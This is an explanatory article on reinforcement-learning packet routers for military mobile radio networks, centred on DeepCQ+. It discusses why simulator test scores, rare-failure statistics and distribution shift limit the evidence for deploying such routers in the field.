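# Reinforcement learning routers in tactical networks: why tests in the training environment do not establish safety in deployment

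## Tactical radio networks and routers that learn

A mobile ad hoc network (MANET) is a group of moving radios that forward one another's packets without fixed infrastructure. Military units and emergency services use these networks where there are no phone masts, or where an earthquake or attack has destroyed them. Each radio, or node, sends, receives and relays packets, so it needs a rule for choosing where to send each packet next. Engineers have traditionally written these rules by hand. Since the early 1990s, researchers have also tried reinforcement learning, in which a program learns the rule by trial and error, usually in a simulated network. The learned rules often score well in the simulator. Whether that justifies relying on them in the field is a safety question, because a lost packet may be a warning or a call for help.

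### How a packet crosses a moving network

Suppose five radios, A to E, are moving through a town. A has a position report for D, which is behind a hill and out of A's range. A sends the report in a packet to B, which queues it until the channel is free and then sends it to C. C sends it to D. Each transfer is called a hop, and after each one the receiver returns a short acknowledgement (ACK).

Suppose C's vehicle turns a corner while the packet is still in B's queue. B transmits and receives no ACK. C may have moved out of range, or its battery may be dead. Two transmissions may have collided. Or C may have received the packet and only the ACK was lost. B cannot distinguish these cases, and they call for different responses: trying again, sending to E, holding the packet, or doing nothing.

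Hand-written protocols differ in when they look for a route. Optimized Link State Routing (OLSR) is proactive, meaning it keeps routes ready before they are needed. Every node regularly broadcasts a short "hello" message, which shows its neighbours that it is in range. Each node then picks a few neighbours as relays, enough to reach every node two hops away, and those relays spread information about the links through the network. Each node uses this information to compute a next hop for every destination. B would already have an entry for D, but the nodes would constantly send messages to maintain routes that may never carry a packet.

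Ad hoc On-Demand Distance Vector routing (AODV) looks for a route only when a packet needs one. The source broadcasts a request, which other nodes repeat until it reaches the destination or a node that has a route there. That node then sends back a reply. If a link on the route later breaks, a node sends an error message, and the search may have to start again. Searching only on demand saves capacity when traffic is light, but the first packet has to wait for a route.

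Under both protocols, a route can go stale after a node finds it but before a packet uses it. *DeepCQ+* (Kaviani, Ryu and colleagues, 2021) points out that many traditional protocols recompute end-to-end routes when the topology changes, and that traffic stalls in the meantime. This happens more often when the nodes move faster.

A network can avoid this problem by not depending on a single next hop. In unicast, a node addresses a packet to one neighbour, while in broadcast it addresses the packet to all neighbours in range. If every node that receives the packet repeats it, the packet floods the network. Flooding copes well with broken links because copies travel by many paths, but it requires many transmissions. In a 30-node network where every node repeats the packet once, delivery takes about 30 transmissions, compared with three for a three-hop route.

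### What sets tactical networks apart

Tactical networks, which connect soldiers and vehicles near the fighting, have little capacity for frequent control messages or flooding. The summary of a NATO research symposium, *Military Communications with Special Focus on Tactical Communications for Network Centric Operations*, describes typical tactical networks as having low bandwidth, variable throughput, unreliable connectivity and tight energy limits, often in urban or other difficult terrain.

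Berg (2015), in *NATO Narrowband Waveform (NBWF)*, simulated a NATO radio standard in which all nodes share one channel, usually 25 kHz wide, and configured it to carry 20 kilobits of payload per second. At that rate, one of Berg's 500-byte test packets occupies the channel for a fifth of a second on every hop, not counting control messages. Berg expected routing traffic to be the main obstacle to building large networks of this type, but did not test this, because the simulator used fixed routes and carried no routing traffic.

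In the same simulations, radio range had no sharp cutoff. With 50-watt vehicle radios and a standard terrain model, the payload always got through below 31 km if nothing collided with it, and never above 37 km. Between those distances, reception was random. The original OLSR, however, treats a link as either up or down.

An enemy can also disrupt the network. Dastangoo, Fossa and Gwon (2014), in *Competing Cognitive Tactical Networks*, note that operators traditionally assign tactical radios a fixed part of the spectrum before deployment, which leaves the radios little room to avoid jamming by adversaries or accidental jamming by their own side. Reactive jammers make this worse. *Coordinated Anti-Jamming Resilience in Swarm Networks via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how they listen for transmissions and interfere only when that does the most damage, which saves energy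 and makes them harder to detect. A link can therefore look fine while idle and fail once traffic moves onto it. Nodes are also lost permanently, and losing a relay in the middle of the network breaks many routes.

A central computer with information about the whole network could in principle assign good routes, but it would have to reach the nodes over the same radio links. *Learning-aided SDC control in mobile ad hoc networks* deals with controllers that lose contact with the mobile nodes they manage and cannot reconfigure them in time. It explores giving the nodes their own control mechanisms, which means each node has to rely on what it can observe.

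Connectivity also varies from place to place. A dense part of a network may have a complete path to D, while a sparse part may never have one at any one moment, so a packet there gets through only if a moving node carries it for a while. Manfredi, Wolfe and colleagues (2024) observe in *Learning an adaptive forwarding strategy for mobile wireless networks* that real networks often contain both conditions, while hand-written strategies tend to suit one or the other. Some protocols switch between strategies, but switching can become unstable when conditions change quickly. Researchers hope a learned router could cover the whole range with one rule.

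### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

B's problem, with a packet for D and several neighbours to choose from, translates fairly directly into the terms of reinforcement learning.

The *state* is everything that affects what happens next, including the position of every node, the length of every queue, and which links a jammer is attacking. B has access to very little of this. Its *observation* includes things like its own queue length, the number of its neighbours, recent ACKs, and how long ago each neighbour last met D. Its *actions* are to send to C, send to E, broadcast, or hold. The *policy* is the rule that maps a node's observation to an action.

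After each action, the router receives a *reward*, a number that scores the result. The designer chooses the rewards, and they strongly affect the policy that training produces. Manfredi and colleagues set separate rewards for holding a packet, transmitting it, delivering it and losing it. If holding and transmitting earn the same reward, training produces a policy that minimises delay regardless of how many transmissions that takes. If transmitting earns a lower reward than holding, the policy uses fewer transmissions but delivers packets more slowly.

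Because a good hop may pay off only several hops later, training aims at the *return*, the sum of rewards over time:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its full value. Manfredi and colleagues set the penalty for losing a packet equal to the discounted total of the penalties for transmitting at every step for ever, which at γ = 0.99 is 100 times the penalty for one transmission.

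A *value function* predicts the return. Routing most often uses the Q-value, which estimates the return from taking a given action in a given state and acting well afterwards. Once a node has reliable Q-values, its policy can be to pick the action with the best one. Training consists of many *episodes*, each a run of the network from start to finish with its own node movements and traffic. Kaviani and colleagues used episodes of 3,000 time slots, each slot long enough for one packet.

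### From Q-routing to frozen neural networks

The idea of learning routes this way goes back to Boyan and Littman (1994), in *Packet Routing in Dynamically Changing Networks*. In their method, Q-routing, each node x keeps a table of estimates Q(d, y): the time a packet for destination d will need if x sends it by way of neighbour y. These Q-values are times, so lower is better. When x sends a packet to y, y immediately returns t, its own best estimate of the time remaining. Node x adds the time q that the packet spent in its queue and the time s that it spent in transmission, and corrects the table:

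change in Q(d, y) = η × [q + s + t − Q(d, y)]

The learning rate η, usually 0.5 in their experiments, sets how far one observation moves the estimate. Suppose x expected delivery to take 10 time units, the packet spent 3 in the queue and 1 in transmission, and y estimates that 8 remain. The new total is 12, so with η = 0.5 the estimate rises from 10 to 11. The quantity in brackets is a temporal-difference error (TD error), the difference between the earlier prediction (10) and the observed time plus the next prediction (12).

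Boyan and Littman tested Q-routing in simulation, in most detail on an irregular grid of 36 nodes with fixed links. Under light traffic, Q-routing was inefficient while it learned the layout, then did about as well as shortest-path routing. Under heavy traffic, shortest-path routing clogged two nodes in the centre, while Q-routing learned to send some packets along longer routes. Q-routing also recovered quickly when Boyan and Littman cut links or raised the load.

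When Boyan and Littman lowered the load again, the algorithm adapted slowly and never returned to the shortest paths. A node updates its estimate only for the neighbour it uses, so if it wrongly estimates that a good route is slow, it avoids that route and doesn't correct the estimate. Sending packets in random directions would fix this, but the stray packets would add to congestion. Boyan and Littman also tried polling every neighbour before each decision, which solved the problem under light load. Under heavy load, traffic swung back and forth between two bottlenecks, and performance was worse than with the basic algorithm.

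*Confidence Based Q-Routing* (Kumar and Miikkulainen, 1998) attaches a confidence value to each estimate. A node makes a larger correction when it has low confidence in its old estimate or high confidence in the incoming one. In the paper's experiments, the method learned faster than Q-routing at low and medium loads, found better routes at high loads, and adapted faster to changes in topology.

Johnston, Danilov and Larson applied the approach to military radio in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach To Adaptive Redundancy For Routing In Tactical Networks* (2018). Their algorithm, which later work calls CQ+, sends redundant copies of packets when the network is changing fast or is still unknown. The copies require extra transmissions, but they make delivery more likely and give the nodes more chances to learn, which avoids a long training period.

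All of these methods store their estimates in tables. Each table entry is for one neighbour and one destination, so it is useless in a different network, and the tables grow with the number of nodes. Kim, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-flow Routing in Heterogeneous Wireless Networks*, give this as a reason for moving to deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table with a neural network. Boyan and Littman had already tried a neural network, with inconclusive results.

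The neural network can take features of a possible next hop as input instead of its identity. In the router that Manfredi and colleagues built, these features include queue length, number of neighbours and estimated distance from the destination. The neural network runs once for each possible next hop, and the router sends the packet to the one with the best Q-value. The same policy therefore works with three neighbours or with ten, and every node can carry a copy. Kim and colleagues also put one pre-trained policy on all nodes, as did Kaviani and colleagues with DeepCQ+, in which a neural network makes CQ+'s choice between unicast and broadcast.

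This makes it possible to do all the learning beforehand. A *frozen policy* is one that developers train in advance and nodes then use without further learning. It still reacts to events, since a longer queue or a missing ACK changes the observation and may change the action, but its mapping from observations to actions stays fixed. If that mapping is wrong for current conditions, failed deliveries will not correct it. A router that learns online, as Q-routing does, can in principle correct itself.

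Park, Manfredi and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning to Generalize Forwarding Strategies for Diverse Mobile Wireless Networks*, give several reasons for giving up online learning. It takes time to converge, especially in sparse networks where nodes seldom meet, and tends to perform poorly until then. It also requires computing power that small devices may lack. Manfredi and colleagues add that a router can only learn if it finds out whether each packet arrived. In a simulator this information is readily available, but in the field it must cross the same unreliable links as the packets. A router that works well only after an hour of mistakes is not much use to a patrol that needs its radios in the first ten minutes.

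Some approaches fall in between. Park and colleagues, for example, train a general policy first and, where necessary, adjust it with a small amount of data from the new setting. People call this sort of advance training "offline", but "offline reinforcement learning" usually means learning from a fixed set of recorded data, with no interaction during training, as *Offline and Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Communications* (2025) explains. The frozen routers above learned by interacting with a simulator, so they do not fit this narrower meaning.

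A frozen policy also appeals to whoever must approve the equipment, because the policy in the field is the same one that was tested. But the approval then depends heavily on the tests.

### How researchers score a router

Recurring measures include the *delivery ratio*, which is the share of packets that reach their destination, and *overhead*, which is the number of transmissions per packet delivered. Kaviani and colleagues also call the delivery ratio goodput, and calculate it by dividing the packets delivered by the packets that entered the network, leaving out duplicates. They also divide overhead by the number of nodes to compare networks of different sizes. If 100 packets enter a ten-node network, 80 arrive and the nodes transmit 400 times, the delivery ratio is 80 per cent, the overhead is 5 and the overhead per node is 0.5.

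*Delay* is the time from a packet's creation to its arrival. Lost packets never arrive, so they have no delay, and Berg's averages leave them out. If nine packets take one second each and the tenth takes 50, the average delay is 5.9 seconds. If the network discards the slow packet, the average drops to one second, even though fewer packets arrive. Delay therefore means little without the delivery ratio. Manfredi and colleagues dealt with the problem by giving packets a larger hop allowance in testing than in training, so that none would expire on the way. They note that a real network would use a small allowance to stop undeliverable packets from circulating.

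It also matters whether results come from a simulator or an emulator. In a *simulator*, software computes everything, including how the nodes move and whether each transmission arrives. This is fast enough for the millions of steps that training requires, but the results depend on how well the modelled radio and movement match real ones. An *emulator* runs real networking software, and sometimes real radios, in real time over an artificial channel. Johnston, Danilov and Larson wrote their router for Linux and ran it in an emulator called CORE. MITRE, an American research organisation, built a system that connects physical radios through hardware that imitates the changing signal loss between moving platforms. It considers this cheaper and more repeatable than field testing and more accurate than pure simulation. Emulators still need tuning to match real equipment. *Reproducing Measured MANET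 Radio Performances Using the EMANE Framework* shows how to make one match the throughput and round-trip time measured on actual tactical radios.

A *field trial* puts real radios on people and vehicles in real terrain. It is expensive, and nobody can repeat a run exactly, which makes it hard to compare two routers fairly. Still, in 2010 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, demonstrated a military MANET with up to 100 nodes in live exercises. The scores that Kaviani, Manfredi, Kim and their colleagues report for their neural routers all come from simulators.

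## The DeepCQ+ router, its tests, and the argument that they are not enough

DeepCQ+ is mostly CQ+, the military radio protocol that learns routes from acknowledgements and sends extra copies of a packet when its confidence in those routes is low. Kaviani and colleagues kept CQ+'s tables and its method for choosing a next hop. They trained a small neural network only to decide whether to send a packet to a single neighbour or broadcast it to all of them.

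### What a node learns from an ACK

A node i stores two numbers for each destination d and each neighbour j. The hop estimate h(i, j, d) is the estimated minimum number of hops a packet needs to reach d through j. The confidence c(i, j, d), between 0 and 1, is the estimated probability that a packet sent through j reaches d.

Nodes keep these numbers current without separate routing messages, because the ACKs carry the information. When j receives a packet for d, it looks up its own best onward neighbour, k, and puts two values in the ACK:

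h_ack = 1 + h(j, k, d)

c_ack = c(j, k, d)

The 1 counts the hop from i to j. If j is the destination, it sends back 1 for both values, meaning one hop and full confidence. Node i then blends the new values with its old ones:

new h = (1 − α) × old h + α × h_ack

new c = (1 − λ) × old c + λ × c_ack

The decay factor λ sets how quickly confidence changes. The weight α is the larger of c_ack and 1 − old c. This is how CQ+ applies Kumar and Miikkulainen's confidence-based correction.

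In the earlier example of five radios in the town, B is trying to get A's report to D, and B's entry for C has h = 2 and c = 0.9. If C loses its direct link to D and has to go through another node, its next ACK might carry h_ack = 3 and c_ack = 0.6. Then α is 0.6, and B's hop estimate rises from 2 to 2.6. With an assumed λ of 0.2, B's confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.84.

If no ACK arrives, B gets no new information about the number of hops, so h stays the same. Confidence c is updated as though c_ack were 0, which lowers it to (1 − λ) × old c. The paper's equations and main text lower c in this way, but its pseudocode leaves both h and c unchanged after a missed ACK. Under the pseudocode's version, the broadcast rule would hardly react to failed transmissions.

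The node chooses the neighbour with the lowest value of h × (1 − c) as its next hop. A short route with high confidence has a value close to zero. For B, the value for C starts at 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. If E has h = 3 and c = 0.6, its value is 1.2, so B chooses C.

### When CQ+ broadcasts

CQ+ decides at random whether to send the packet to that best neighbour alone or to broadcast it. The probability of a broadcast is

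P = ε + (1 − c)(1 − ε)

where c is the confidence in the best neighbour and ε is a small minimum, which makes a node broadcast now and then even when its confidence is high, so that it keeps discovering routes.

Suppose ε is 0.05 and λ is again 0.2. C's vehicle turns the corner, and B receives no ACKs for its transmissions to C, while B's entry for E does not change.

| Missed ACKs | Confidence in C | Probability of broadcast | h × (1 − c) for C |
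|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.145 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 1.08 |

After three misses, B broadcasts more often than not. A fourth miss raises C's value to 1.26, which is worse than E's 1.2, so E becomes the best neighbour. The broadcast probability then drops to 0.43, because it now depends on B's confidence in E. B does all this within four transmissions, using only a few multiplications.

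Kaviani and colleagues point out that the rule is limited because it depends on a single number, c. The current value of c does not show whether confidence has been at 0.46 for an hour or has just fallen from 0.9. The rule also does not take into account whether B's second and third best neighbours offer a decent alternative. In their simulations, CQ+ delivered a high share of packets in many scenarios, but it used a lot of broadcasts to do so. They wanted to reduce the number of broadcasts without losing deliveries.

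### What the neural network replaces

The DeepCQ+ policy replaces only the formula for P. Its input covers a few neighbours, for example the best four, ranked by h × (1 − c). For each neighbour, it includes c, h, and how much both have changed since the last observation. Two more inputs describe what the node that sent the packet did previously and whether the packet came by unicast or broadcast. With four neighbours, that makes 18 numbers. The policy outputs a probability of broadcasting, and the node broadcasts with that probability. Otherwise, it unicasts the packet to the neighbour CQ+ would have chosen.

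This is a very small neural network by current standards. Kaviani and colleagues list its layers as 16, 8, 8 and 4 units, which means a few hundred adjustable weights. The input does not include the number or identities of the nodes in the radio network, so a new radio can join without retraining. Some earlier neural routers learned a separate policy for each node and needed retraining whenever a node was added. The input also omits queue lengths, so the policy can detect congestion only through its effects on c and h.

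DeepCQ+ is therefore only partly frozen. Its tables keep changing in the field, so B will still detect that C has gone quiet, but the way B responds stays fixed. This limits the harm a bad policy can do, since it can only broadcast too often or too rarely, but either can be serious. Too many broadcasts fill a slow shared channel with copies of packets that would have arrived anyway. With too few, B keeps sending single copies to C after it has driven away, until C's confidence has fallen far enough for E to rank above it.

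What the policy learned depends on the reward. Kaviani and colleagues describe a first version in which the reward for each action equals the probability that CQ+ would have given it. They expected this to produce roughly a neural copy of CQ+, with no particular incentive to save transmissions. The version they call DeepCQ+ uses a different reward:

reward = w₁ × [packet delivered] − w₂ × [no ACK received] − w₃ × (ACKs received ÷ number of nodes)

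Each bracket is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards every node that contributed to a delivery. The second penalises a transmission that nobody acknowledged. The third penalises copies, because each ACK comes from a node that has just received the packet. In a 12-node network, it subtracts 5/12 of w₃ for a broadcast that five neighbours acknowledge and 1/12 of w₃ for a successful unicast.

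Training thus pushes the policy to broadcast when the risk of getting no response outweighs the overhead of the extra copies. That risk depends on how often links fail, which the simulator determined during training. Training where links seldom fail gives the policy less incentive to send redundant copies than training where they fail constantly.

### Training on 12 nodes, testing on more

Kaviani and colleagues trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected and limits how much each update can change the policy. Training took 50 million steps, or about 15,000 episodes, in a simulator that the team wrote in Python. Every episode had 12 nodes and one flow, which is a stream of packets from one source to one destination.

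The DeepCQ+ researchers simulated movement with the Gauss-Markov model, which avoids the sudden stops and sharp turns of simpler models. They concede that the popular movement models are generally not realistic. To add variety, they divided the area between source and destination into five regions and made nodes move faster nearer the centre.

The tests went well beyond these settings, at least according to the paper's list of parameters:

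| | Training | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 12 | 5 to 50 |
| Flows | 1 | 1 to 4 |
| Size of region (relative) | 1 | 2 |
| Level of movement (relative) | 1 | 5 |

DeepCQ+ had 10 to 25 per cent less overhead than CQ+ and a delivery ratio 1 to 5 per cent higher. If CQ+ makes 20 transmissions for each packet delivered, DeepCQ+ would make 15 to 18. Hop counts did not noticeably increase. Since both routers choose the next hop in the same way, Kaviani and colleagues could attribute the saving entirely to better decisions about when to broadcast. A saving of this size is useful on a channel where every transmission keeps all the other radios waiting.

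The range of network sizes tested is less clear. The parameter list gives 5 to 50 nodes, the text describing the results gives 10 to 30, and the caption of the results figure gives 12 to 30. The published curves therefore support a claim about networks of up to 30 nodes, two and a half times the training size, but do not show performance at 50.

Kaviani and colleagues also report that 12 nodes was the smallest training size from which the results carried over to 30 nodes, which implies that they tried smaller training networks and the resulting policies did not carry over. The finding shows that generalisation to larger networks is possible, but that it depended on the training size, a choice the team could check only by running the larger networks. If they settled on 12 because it worked at 30, the 30-node test helped to select the policy and is not a fully independent check on it.

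Another limitation is that the reported gains are relative to CQ+. Suppose CQ+ delivers 90 per cent of packets in easy conditions and 50 per cent in harsh ones, while DeepCQ+ delivers 92 and 52 per cent. DeepCQ+ keeps its two-point advantage in harsh conditions but loses nearly half the packets. That stable advantage is a good reason to prefer DeepCQ+ to CQ+, but the delivery ratio itself matters more to a commander who needs to know whether messages will get through.

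The most important limitation is that every test ran in the simulator that had produced the training data. The team varied the number of nodes, their speed, the area and the traffic, but the same code still determined when a transmission succeeded and when an ACK came back. The older protocol, CQ+, had been tested more realistically in this respect. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach To Adaptive Redundancy For Routing In Tactical Networks* reports on a version that ran as Linux software in an emulator.

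A later paper from the same team shows how simple such a simulated radio can be. In *DeepMPR*, Kaviani, Ryu and colleagues (2023) trained a related policy for packets addressed to the whole network. In their tests, the propagation model accounted only for range, and links began to lose packets at 200 metres and disconnected at 250. They assumed a data rate of 1 megabit per second, 50 times the payload rate in Berg's simulations of the NATO narrowband radio.

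### The developers' two accounts of robustness

In 2021, Kaviani and colleagues presented robustness as perhaps their most significant result. They wrote that DeepCQ+ keeps "remarkably similar performance gains under many scenarios that it was not trained for". They argued that this makes the router more practical because real networks will probably fall outside the range of any training.

A year later, five of the seven authors published *DeepADMR* (Yahja, Kaviani and colleagues, 2022). *DeepADMR* states that the performance of algorithms such as DeepCQ+ is "only verified within the trained and tested environments", and that using them in the tactical domain therefore carries high risk. It adds that a learned policy needs retraining to reach similar performance in a different environment, and that deploying one without a way to detect anomalies can cause missions to fail. It also argues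 that resilience should count for more than overhead and delivery ratio, the two measures on which DeepCQ+ had beaten CQ+.

The two papers do not strictly contradict each other. "Trained and tested" includes the larger and faster networks of 2021, and a router can do well in all of those and remain unverified everywhere else. Each paper also had something to promote. The first introduced a router, which is more useful the more widely it works. The second introduced a detector that warns when a router is in unfamiliar conditions, which is only worth building if those conditions are dangerous.

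Still, the two papers are hard to reconcile on 50-node networks. The 2021 paper includes 50 nodes in its test range, but the later paper lists 50 nodes among the anomalies that the detector is supposed to catch. Yahja and colleagues repeat that DeepCQ+ scales properly with network size, but say they still observed surprising outcomes in very large networks. These surprises were unusual TD errors, which do not necessarily mean poor delivery. The team had also retrained the policy with a slightly different reward, which each node can calculate from its own ACKs, so the 2021 version might have behaved differently. Even so, the developers came to regard a network size from their original test range as a strong departure from what the policy had learned.

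### The argument against relying on the score

Yahja and colleagues make the case against relying on such tests in a few sentences. Spelled out, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A test score is an average over the conditions that the testers sampled.
2. Conditions in the field differ from those conditions.
3. When conditions differ, performance can fall, and the score sets no limit on how far.
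4. In tactical use the loss is costly, and retraining comes too late to prevent it.

Therefore, the score alone does not justify deployment.

Suppose a router delivers 95 per cent of packets in testing. In the field, conditions match the tests 80 per cent of the time, and the router does equally well. For the other 20 per cent, the tests provide no information, so the router might deliver everything or nothing. If traffic is steady, the overall delivery ratio could be anywhere between 76 and 96 per cent. Even if an average of 76 per cent sounds tolerable, the additional losses would all occur in unfamiliar conditions, which could well be when the enemy starts jamming. In practice, nobody knows how often field conditions will match the tests.

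More simulation of the same kind would reduce only the uncertainty about the 95 per cent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey of learned control in mobile phone networks, notes that researchers typically train such systems in simulations, emulators or digital twins. It gives the usual definition of the "sim-to-real gap", which is based on how a policy performs in the physical environment. Since the best possible policy for that environment is generally unknown, engineers have to estimate the gap by comparing the trained policy with the strongest alternative they can run on the physical system. A team that has only a simulator cannot make this comparison.

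Training the *DeepMPR* policy for 15 million steps took a day on 128 processors. At that pace, retraining DeepCQ+ for 50 million steps would take more than three days. The work before and after retraining might be a bigger obstacle than the computing time. Someone would first have to work out what had changed in the field and reproduce it in the simulator, and later send the new weights to every radio over the failing network.

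A defender of the router could reasonably object to this argument at two points. The first is the claim that field conditions differ from the tests, since a difference matters only if it affects the router. DeepCQ+ kept its advantage when its developers changed the number of nodes, the speed and the traffic to settings it had never trained on, which is evidence that it will cope with further changes of the same sort.

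How far this evidence applies to a new change depends on whether that change resembles the ones already tested. More nodes or faster movement alter how often ACKs go missing, but a missing ACK still usually means what it meant in training, that the neighbour did not get the packet. When a jammer is close to the sender, the neighbour has received the packet and may already have passed it on, but the sender cannot hear the ACK. Sending extra copies then mostly wastes capacity, and runs with more nodes would not have prepared the policy for this. Yahja and colleagues trained their version without any jamming and used this situation as a test case for the detector.

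The claim that retraining comes too late is also open to question. Park and colleagues trained a general policy on 80,000 time steps of data per setting, then needed only 1,000 steps from a real road network in one city to adjust it for use on road networks in two cities. If small corrections like this are often sufficient, a unit could record data on its first day in a new area and have a better router soon after. This would help with slow or lasting changes such as new terrain, but not much with a jammer that appears during an operation. Someone would also still have to get the updated policy onto the radios.

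So the argument still holds, mainly because its conclusion is limited to what a developer can justify from the score alone. It doesn't apply to a developer who adds other kinds of evidence.

### What does not follow

The argument does not show that DeepCQ+ will fail in the field. A router can do well in conditions that nobody tested, and some have. Kim and colleagues trained a routing policy in networks where no node moved, then tested it with some of the relays moving at random. It still beat the protocols they compared it with under two models of movement, although its performance declined slightly over time under one of them. The lack of moving nodes in training was therefore not enough reason to predict that the policy would fail.

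If good test scores are not enough to approve DeepCQ+, they are not enough to approve a hand-written protocol like CQ+ either. An engineer who chooses ε and λ for CQ+ also has some range of conditions in mind, and probably picks values that did well in a simulator or an emulator. The jammer near the sender also distorts CQ+'s routing decisions, because each missing ACK lowers c, and the formula then produces more broadcasts. The next-hop rule can produce odd choices too. It multiplies hops by 1 − c, so a ten-hop route with a confidence of 1 scores zero and beats a one-hop route with a confidence of 0.99.

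Without running any tests, an engineer can establish more about CQ+ than about DeepCQ+. Under the CQ+ formula, the probability of a broadcast never drops below ε, and it rises whenever confidence in the best neighbour falls. Nothing in the training of DeepCQ+ guarantees either property. The trained policy may well have both, but its developers would have to check, including for combinations of inputs that never came up in the simulator.

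## What a test score does and does not measure

The argument against relying on DeepCQ+'s scores starts from the premise that a test score is an average over the conditions that the testers sampled. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which deals with policies that face new settings without further training, gives this idea a precise form. Each episode has a *context*, meaning everything that the designer or a random seed fixes before the episode starts. In a simulated radio network, the context includes the number of nodes, their speed, the terrain and the traffic. The expected score of a policy is then

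score = sum over all contexts c of p(c) × R(c)

where p(c) is the probability that a test uses context c, and R(c) is the policy's average return in that context. R can equally stand for the delivery ratio.

Nobody can calculate this sum exactly, so testers draw some contexts, run the policy in each and average the results. This average can mislead in three ways. With too few runs, it may differ from the true average by chance. It may be accurate but hide rare runs in which almost nothing arrives. The probabilities p(c) used in the test may also differ from those in the field. More runs of the same kind reduce the chance error but don't fix the other two problems.

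### How many runs, and what counts as one

For scores between 0 and 1, such as delivery ratios, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance error. With 95 per cent confidence, the true average over n independent runs is at least

observed average − √(1.5 / n)

If a router delivers an average of 95 per cent of packets over 50 runs, the margin of error is 17 percentage points, so the true average could be as low as 78 per cent. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses this inequality to certify policies that a buyer cannot look inside. It ran 10,000 episodes for each policy and type of disturbance, which reduces the margin to 1.2 points.

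The runs have to be independent. The 3,000 time slots in a DeepCQ+ episode are not separate tests, because one badly placed relay can spoil hundreds of slots in a row. *Passive Reconnaissance of Routing-Layer Defenses in OLSR-Based MANETs using ML* (2026) deals with this problem by treating each simulation run as a unit and keeping its four related measurements together when calculating error margins.

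Testing a router 1,000 times in each of three towns gives precise results for those towns but only three data points about towns in general. *Once is Never Enough* (2021), a study of simulations of the anonymity network Tor, concludes that it may be better to run each simulation in a newly sampled network than to repeat simulations in the same one.

Testers also need to freeze the policy before they draw the test episodes. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) makes this a condition of its statistical bounds for a learned controller, and requires the test draws to be independent of training and model selection. If a team trains 20 routers and keeps the one with the best test score, that score is partly luck, and the team needs new test episodes to measure the chosen router's performance.

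### Failures that an average conceals

Suppose one router delivers 95 per cent of packets in every run, while another delivers all of them in 19 runs out of 20 and none in the remaining run. Both average 95 per cent, but the second leaves a unit without communications one time in 20. To tell them apart, testers have to define a failure, such as a run in which fewer than half the packets arrive, and count failures separately from the average.

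Often they will count none. If each run fails with probability p, the probability that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

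*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95 per cent confidence here means this: if the true failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures in the tests would be at most 5 per cent. It does not mean that the rate is 95 per cent likely to be below the limit. That probability also depends on what was known before the tests. One failure in 300 runs raises the limit from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

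Thirty thousand runs is about twice as many episodes as DeepCQ+ was trained on. That many runs is practical in a simulator, but with real radios, at an hour per run, it would take almost three and a half years of continuous testing.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) show in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* how easily a normal test can miss a rare failure. They trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling, and the typical trained agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would need more than 300,000 episodes, more than the agent's entire training, for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fall. They also compared 50 versions of the agent from different stages of training. In random tests, 36 never fell, so those tests could not distinguish between them. A targeted search for difficult starting positions exposed weak versions and led to a choice that was more than three times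 as reliable.

### The wrong mix of conditions

A deployed router should be judged by its average performance over the conditions it meets in use. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) similarly defines a robot's mean performance over a distribution of real-world environments. A simulator score averages over a different distribution, so it can differ from the router's average performance in deployment even if the simulation is perfectly realistic.

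Suppose a router delivers 98 per cent of packets without jamming and 60 per cent with it. If 5 per cent of test runs include jamming, its score is 96.1 per cent. If the enemy jams 40 per cent of the time, the same router delivers 82.8 per cent. If the team reports the two results separately, a commander can recalculate the average for any mix of the two conditions. The commander cannot include a condition that never came up in the tests, because there is no measured delivery rate for it.

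In *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020) studied Pensieve, a learned video streaming controller that chooses the picture quality of each video segment. They used mobile network data from Norway and Belgium and four artificial datasets. Pensieve beat a simple hand-written rule when the training and test data came from the same distribution, but usually did worse than the rule when they came from different distributions, sometimes by a large margin. A developer who tested Pensieve only on data set aside from the training dataset would have missed these failures.

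Reporting the generalisation gap (performance in the training conditions minus performance in new ones) only partly solves the problem. A router that acted at random might have a gap near zero, because it would perform equally badly in both. The gap also depends on which new conditions the testers chose.

### New seeds, new values and new mechanisms

Some test conditions differ from the training conditions much more than others. The smallest change is a new random seed, which changes the nodes' starting positions and movements but not the simulator's settings. Good results show that the policy did more than memorise its training episodes, and give a fair estimate of its performance under those settings. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this a weak test of generalisation but still recommends it as the standard for the field, where researchers had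 often scored policies on the same environments they used for training.

A more demanding test changes a parameter, such as the speed of the nodes. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) distinguishes between interpolation, where the test values are similar to those in training, and extrapolation, where they are different. A test can also combine familiar values in new ways. If training paired fast nodes only with light traffic and slow nodes only with heavy traffic, fast nodes with heavy traffic would be new to the policy.

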